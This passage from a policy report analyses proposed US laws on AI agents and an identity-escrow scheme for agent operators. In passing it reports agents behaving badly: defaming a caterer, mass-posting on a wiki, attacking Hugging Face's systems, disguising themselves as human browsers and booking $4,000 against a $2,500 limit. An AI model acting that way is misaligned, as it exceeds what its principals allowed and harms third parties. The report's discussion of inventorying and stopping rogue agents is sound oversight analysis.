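4. If a court orders disclosure, the holder gives the operator's name to the person entitled to it, but not to the public.

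Companies that register web addresses already offer something similar by listing a substitute contact in public records and forwarding messages to the owner. Escrow also resembles Chan and colleagues' idea of showing a user's identity only to certain authorities, but with escrow an independent organisation would control access to the identity.

Forwarding complaints may be more useful than revealing names. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh first needed someone to switch the agent off, and an escrow holder could have passed on that request the same day. The operator might have ignored the request, since they left the agent running for six days. The holder should therefore be able to cancel the code, and platforms should suspend any agent whose code is no longer valid.

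The main danger is that the holder's records would attract thieves, as well as governments looking for their critics. Splitting each record between two organisations would reduce the risk. Suppose each operator's identity is represented by a number from 0 to 999, and one operator's number is 731. A computer picks a random number in that range, say 412, for one organisation and gives the other organisation 319, so that the two add up to 731. (If a total is over 999, the organisations subtract 1,000.) Either number alone fits every possible identity equally well, so a thief would have to break into both organisations. A government could still order both to cooperate if they were in the same country, so operators who need protection from their own government should be able to choose holders abroad.

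Platforms shouldn't demand escrow for every account. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and they would still let agents without IDs use services. Under a similar escrow rule, an agent could post a few comments anonymously but would need a code to message hundreds of strangers.

An agent like the one that defamed the caterer could still avoid this by using an ordinary mailbox, unless the email company also limited how many strangers an account without a code could contact.

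## What proposed laws would change

The main American bills about agents would change several rules, but none would create an identity escrow. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to give agents access. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in Congress and a similar bill in New York would require software to identify itself to websites. The Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations find agents on their own networks and block them.

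| Bill | Sponsors | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Warner | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 July 2026 |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, House (H.R. 9915) | Lee, Foushee and Bilirakis | Went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, Senate | Wicker and Luján | Introduced on 18 November |
| New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Gianaris and Otis | Passed the legislature and was on the governor's desk on 20 July |
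| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer and Lawler | Introduced in the House on 9 September |

The federal bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though sponsors often reintroduce lapsed bills. Sen. Mark Warner, for example, has been introducing a related bill since 2019 that would let people hand their social media settings to an outside service, according to his office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026).

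### A right to bring an agent

Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June and introduced the bill in July as its only sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Amazon would surely qualify, but the organiser's three booking sites probably wouldn't. The draft doesn't define "customers", so a company that runs a free service might argue that it has none, although the draft is plainly meant to include social media.

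Each user of a large platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to manage their purchases, posts, account settings and other interactions "on the same terms as a user". The user would have to expressly authorise the agent for a limited scope and be able to cancel the permission. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents. The version introduced in July has the same main parts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

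The draft gives the right to appoint an agent to an "end user" of the platform, so it is unclear whether an agent could open an account for someone. A platform could argue that a person without an account is not yet an end user and must register before appointing an agent. The draft also gives an agent no more access than its user has.

Amazon's terms let it restrict any agent at its sole discretion, and the draft would remove most of that discretion. Amazon could still refuse an agent if the provider hadn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn permission. It could also refuse an agent that failed Amazon's published security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the provider and allow time to fix the problem. The draft suggests 14 days. The provider could then appeal to the FTC.

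Platforms could charge for unusually heavy use, as long as the fee was proportionate to the cost and risk. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

The bill provides for a separate interface for agents, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. People using Perplexity's Comet browser on Amazon would therefore still depend on Amazon's terms and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on access, unless Perplexity registered and used the new interface.

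### What the agent would owe its user

The draft would give agents duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing the user foreseeable harm
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
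- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission

The draft would require providers to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and providers couldn't use their terms of service to remove these duties. This would be a real change, since providers have generally used those terms to disclaim responsibility for what their agents do. The draft relies on the FTC for enforcement, so users could complain to the agency, but the draft doesn't give them a right to sue.

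The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. At the current maximum fine of $53,088 per violation, a provider that misused 10,000 users' data could in theory owe about $531 million.

The draft would let providers charge for their agents. Warner's office thinks providers could also earn commissions on purchases made through affiliate links, if the agent still puts the user first. This would need close supervision, since a commission gives the provider a reason to favor one shop over another. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the limits on data to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees.

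The draft bill doesn't specify when an agent binds its user or who pays, so the organiser would still have to argue about the $4,000 booking under existing contract law. The bill would direct the FTC to set up a working group of federal agencies on preventing harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The group might eventually propose a rule on who pays.

### Registration and technical standards

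Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the new interfaces. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft is unclear on whether an agent may start work before that evaluation is complete. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless evidence showed otherwise.

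Warner's office says registration would keep out malicious apps that pretend to help users, such as the quiz app that collected Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A register would also save each platform from investigating every provider. However, the draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. The student with OpenClaw on a laptop would have to register with a federal agency before using it on Amazon through the interface, which people who shop by hand don't have to do.

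NIST would have 180 days to identify open technical standards, or to write model standards if none existed. The standards would cover messaging, social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services. They would also cover limited delegation credentials that can be cancelled immediately, checks on an agent's identity and registration, and records that an auditor can inspect.

The timetable looks optimistic. NIST hasn't yet produced a draft project description for its existing project on agent identity. The draft law would also require platforms to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline, so some platforms could build an interface and then have to change it.

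### Would the AI AGENT Act work?

Sen. Mark Warner argues that "consumers deserve a real choice in the marketplace". Without rules, he expects dominant platforms to hold back competing agents or steer people to their own products. Amazon has already excluded Comet and Muse. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) adds that, with rules, new companies could compete with the largest ones on equal terms.

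Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, finds encouraging precedents in telephone regulation. In 1968 the FCC made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own equipment, and later rules let people keep their numbers when they switched companies. Both helped competition. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, also mentions a less encouraging precedent, the EU's Digital Markets Act. It already requires the largest platforms to open themselves to competitors' services, but regulators have found this hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

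Her main doubts are about checking whether an agent has been loyal. Records of an agent's reasoning aren't reliable enough to show why it acted as it did, and when several agents work together it may be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result. People also want several things from a purchase, such as a low price, good quality and a clear conscience, so an agent that picks a more expensive shop may have favoured the provider's partner or guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

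This objection applies much more to some duties than others. Nobody needs to understand an agent's reasoning to see that $4,000 exceeds a $2,500 limit, or that a provider sold a customer's data. The FTC could enforce the duties on limits, data and records from the start, and wait until auditing improves to judge whether an agent found the best deal.

Goodman's concern about the FTC itself is harder to answer. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A president who disliked a provider could pressure the FTC to deregister it, which would shut the provider's agents out of the new interfaces on every large platform at once. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the FTC to prove its case to a judge before removing a provider, except in an emergency.

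### Making software identify itself

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would favor websites. A text of the bill dated 17 July, six days before its introduction, defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website. Its examples include AI agents, but also clients and user agents, technical terms for ordinary web browsers. The definition therefore seems to include the browser of a person reading the news.

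A *stealth* bot is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, especially by failing to send an accurate user-agent string or to explain how it will use a page's content. The bill doesn't ban stealth bots as such. It prohibits:

1. deploying or directing a stealth bot, or causing someone to deploy one, in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation
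2. intentionally making a bot look like a person, if the bot is used with a generative AI model or service

The proposed law would ban burdening a site, even without bad intent. It would also ban intentional disguise, even if it causes no harm. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue for damages. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki. Had the bill been in force, the maximum penalty would have been $901 million if each post counted as a violation, or $53,000 if the whole episode counted as one. Courts would have to settle such questions because the bill doesn't give the FTC power to do so through regulations.

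### Would an assistant in its user's browser be caught?

Comet's Assistant would count as a bot because it is an AI agent. It would probably also count as a stealth bot, since Comet has used Amazon's store without disclosing that an agent was at work.

One customer's order for paper towels doesn't burden Amazon's servers, so Amazon would have to argue that the Assistant burdens its commercial operation, perhaps by ignoring the sponsored products that a person would see. If a court accepted that, almost any undisclosed shopping agent could break the law. A court might instead require a more direct burden, such as extra server costs or disputed orders.

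The ban on disguise is the greater risk for a browser assistant. Comet always uses generative AI, so the dispute would be over whether someone intentionally made it look human. Perplexity could argue that Comet uses an ordinary browser's name only to help pages display properly, but the FTC would surely cite Perplexity's refusal to adopt an identifying string that Amazon could recognise.

Most of the risk would therefore fall on providers. A customer who installed Comet without thinking about user-agent strings would have a good defence, unlike an operator who set up OpenClaw to imitate a person. Perplexity couldn't rely on the argument that won in the Ninth Circuit, that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, because the bill also covers whoever directs a bot or causes its deployment.

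### New York's bill for news sites

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a crawler in nearly the same words and also names AI agents, but it protects only news sources. To qualify, a source must do work comparable to traditional journalism, spend a substantial amount on it, publish at least monthly, correct its errors and have at least 1,000 monthly users in New York. The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) has the same terms.

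The software would have to name itself, its version and the company behind it, and list every purpose for which the content could be used. Operators would be barred from deploying an undisclosed crawler in a way that would burden a news source or cause it economic harm. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation. Economic harm is a broad test. If the organiser's agent reads a newspaper's review of a venue, for example, the newspaper loses a reader who might have seen an advertisement.

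The bill would also help publishers trace operators. A publisher could ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes an internet company identify a suspected violator before anyone has sued. The clerk would have to issue it within a reasonable time, and the bill doesn't require notice to the suspected violator or evidence of a violation. These rules would protect anonymity much less than the *Dendrite* conditions for unmasking an anonymous writer.

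EFF's *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026) reported on 20 July that the legislature had passed the bill and that it was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. If she signs it, it takes effect 90 days later. Anyone whose agent reads news sites should check whether she has signed it before relying on the current rules.

### Publishers against anonymous access

Publishers have lobbied hard for these bills. More than 300 went to Washington in the week of 1 October to press Congress to pass the federal one (Abu-Fadel, *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill*, 2026). When the Senate version appeared in November, 131 organisations supported it (News/Media Alliance, *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill*, 2026). The Senate bill's sponsors are Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat (Editor and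 Publisher, *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*, 2026).

Danielle Coffey, head of the publishers' trade association News/Media Alliance, said its members were "drowning in bot traffic". Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, complained in a statement published by the office of Rep. Laurel Lee that AI companies use disguised bots to take journalism and then compete with it. A publisher can't charge, limit or block software it doesn't recognise, so requiring software to identify itself would make the publisher's other defences more useful.

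The sponsors also say that bots produce more than half of the world's web traffic (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026)). That figure covers all automated traffic, including traffic from search engines and other software that identifies itself, so it doesn't show how much traffic comes from stealth bots.

EFF accepts that publishers have legitimate worries about overloaded servers and lost advertising, but argues that anonymous crawling also serves the public. The Markup used crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to see whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. ProPublica simulated an Amazon customer and found that Amazon steered shoppers to more expensive products. If these non-profit newsrooms had disclosed their software's purpose, Amazon could have blocked it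 or shown it different results.

The federal bill might allow both investigations, because occasional searches wouldn't burden Amazon and the ban on disguise applies only in connection with generative AI. But a reporter who repeated The Markup's work today might well use a language model to sort the results, and the Firefox disguise could then be unlawful. The New York bill wouldn't apply, because Amazon isn't a news source.

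Daly and Noble (2026), writing for EFF in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, acknowledge that badly configured or malicious bots can slow a website or take it offline. Their title is a fair criticism, because software could give its name and purpose, send a million requests an hour, and break neither of the bill's prohibitions. A crawler that sends few requests but claims to be Firefox might break one.

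Requiring identification is much easier to justify for agents that log in, buy things, post or send messages than for software that occasionally reads public pages. A better bill would require it of the first group and of any software that makes more than a set number of requests. It would also need to give honest agents a chance of access, which Warner's bill would do only on the very largest platforms.

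### Finding agents inside an organisation

The Stop Rogue AI Act followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Until then, Washington had been slow to respond to such incidents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill concerns agents operating inside the networks of companies and federal agencies. Employees may have started these agents, or the agents may have arrived in a supplier's software.

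A bill introduced by Rep. Josh Gottheimer would have NIST write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of AI agents, verifying who built and runs each one, watching for misbehaviour and cutting off access, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. For other organisations, the standards would serve as guidance.

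A NIST standard for AI agents would help a hotel chain if a sales assistant secretly installed OpenClaw on a work laptop and let it write to customers. The chain could find the agent and stop it before customers complained. The standard would be much less useful to a volunteer who runs a wiki and has no security staff to apply it.

The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, and Infoblox, which sells tools for managing the internet's domain name system and particularly welcomes standards built on that system. Their expertise is useful, but NIST should make sure the standards don't simply describe these companies' products. Monitoring agents can also reveal a lot about the employees who use them, so organisations would need rules on who may read the records.

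### The venue case under each bill

The table supposes that each bill is in force and that the organiser uses a hosted agent such as a Dot.

| What the agent does | AI AGENT Act | Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | New York bill | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens accounts at three booking sites | Probably no right of entry, because the sites are too small | Unlawful if someone disguised the agent as human, or if it burdens the sites undisclosed | No effect, because they aren't news sites | No direct effect |
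| Emails 60 venues | No limit | No duty to tell the venues | No effect | No limit |
| Emails 15 homeowners | No protection for the homeowners | No duty to tell the homeowners | No effect | No protection for the homeowners |
| Books for $4,000 against a $2,500 limit | May break the duty to follow directions, but doesn't cancel the booking | No effect on the booking | No effect | The company's own controls might stop it |

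The AI AGENT Act might not help with the booking either if the agent dealt only with small sites. The draft's duties apply only to custodial user agents, which it defines by their dealings with large platforms.

### What the bills leave out

None of the bills would limit unsolicited email. Warner's bill would require an agent to be loyal to its user, not to the people it contacts, so an agent looking for customers would still have good reason to keep emailing them. The stealth-bot bill would at most require an agent that opens Gmail in a browser to identify itself to Google, not to the person who receives the email. The iLands agents could therefore have registered, identified themselves to every website and still sent the same emails.

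Congress could fix some of this through Warner's register. It could require registered providers to check a shared stop list and limit how many messages each recipient gets from all their agents combined. These rules wouldn't cover an unregistered agent with an ordinary mailbox, but they would cover the companies that run agents for millions of people.

The bills also do little for outsiders after something has gone wrong. None would require a provider to tell a website's owner that the provider's agents had misbehaved there, though DseWiki's host could reasonably have expected to be told. Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a public database of AI incidents, but Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the reporting as voluntary. None of the bills would compensate the caterer, who would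 still need to identify the student and hope the student had insurance.
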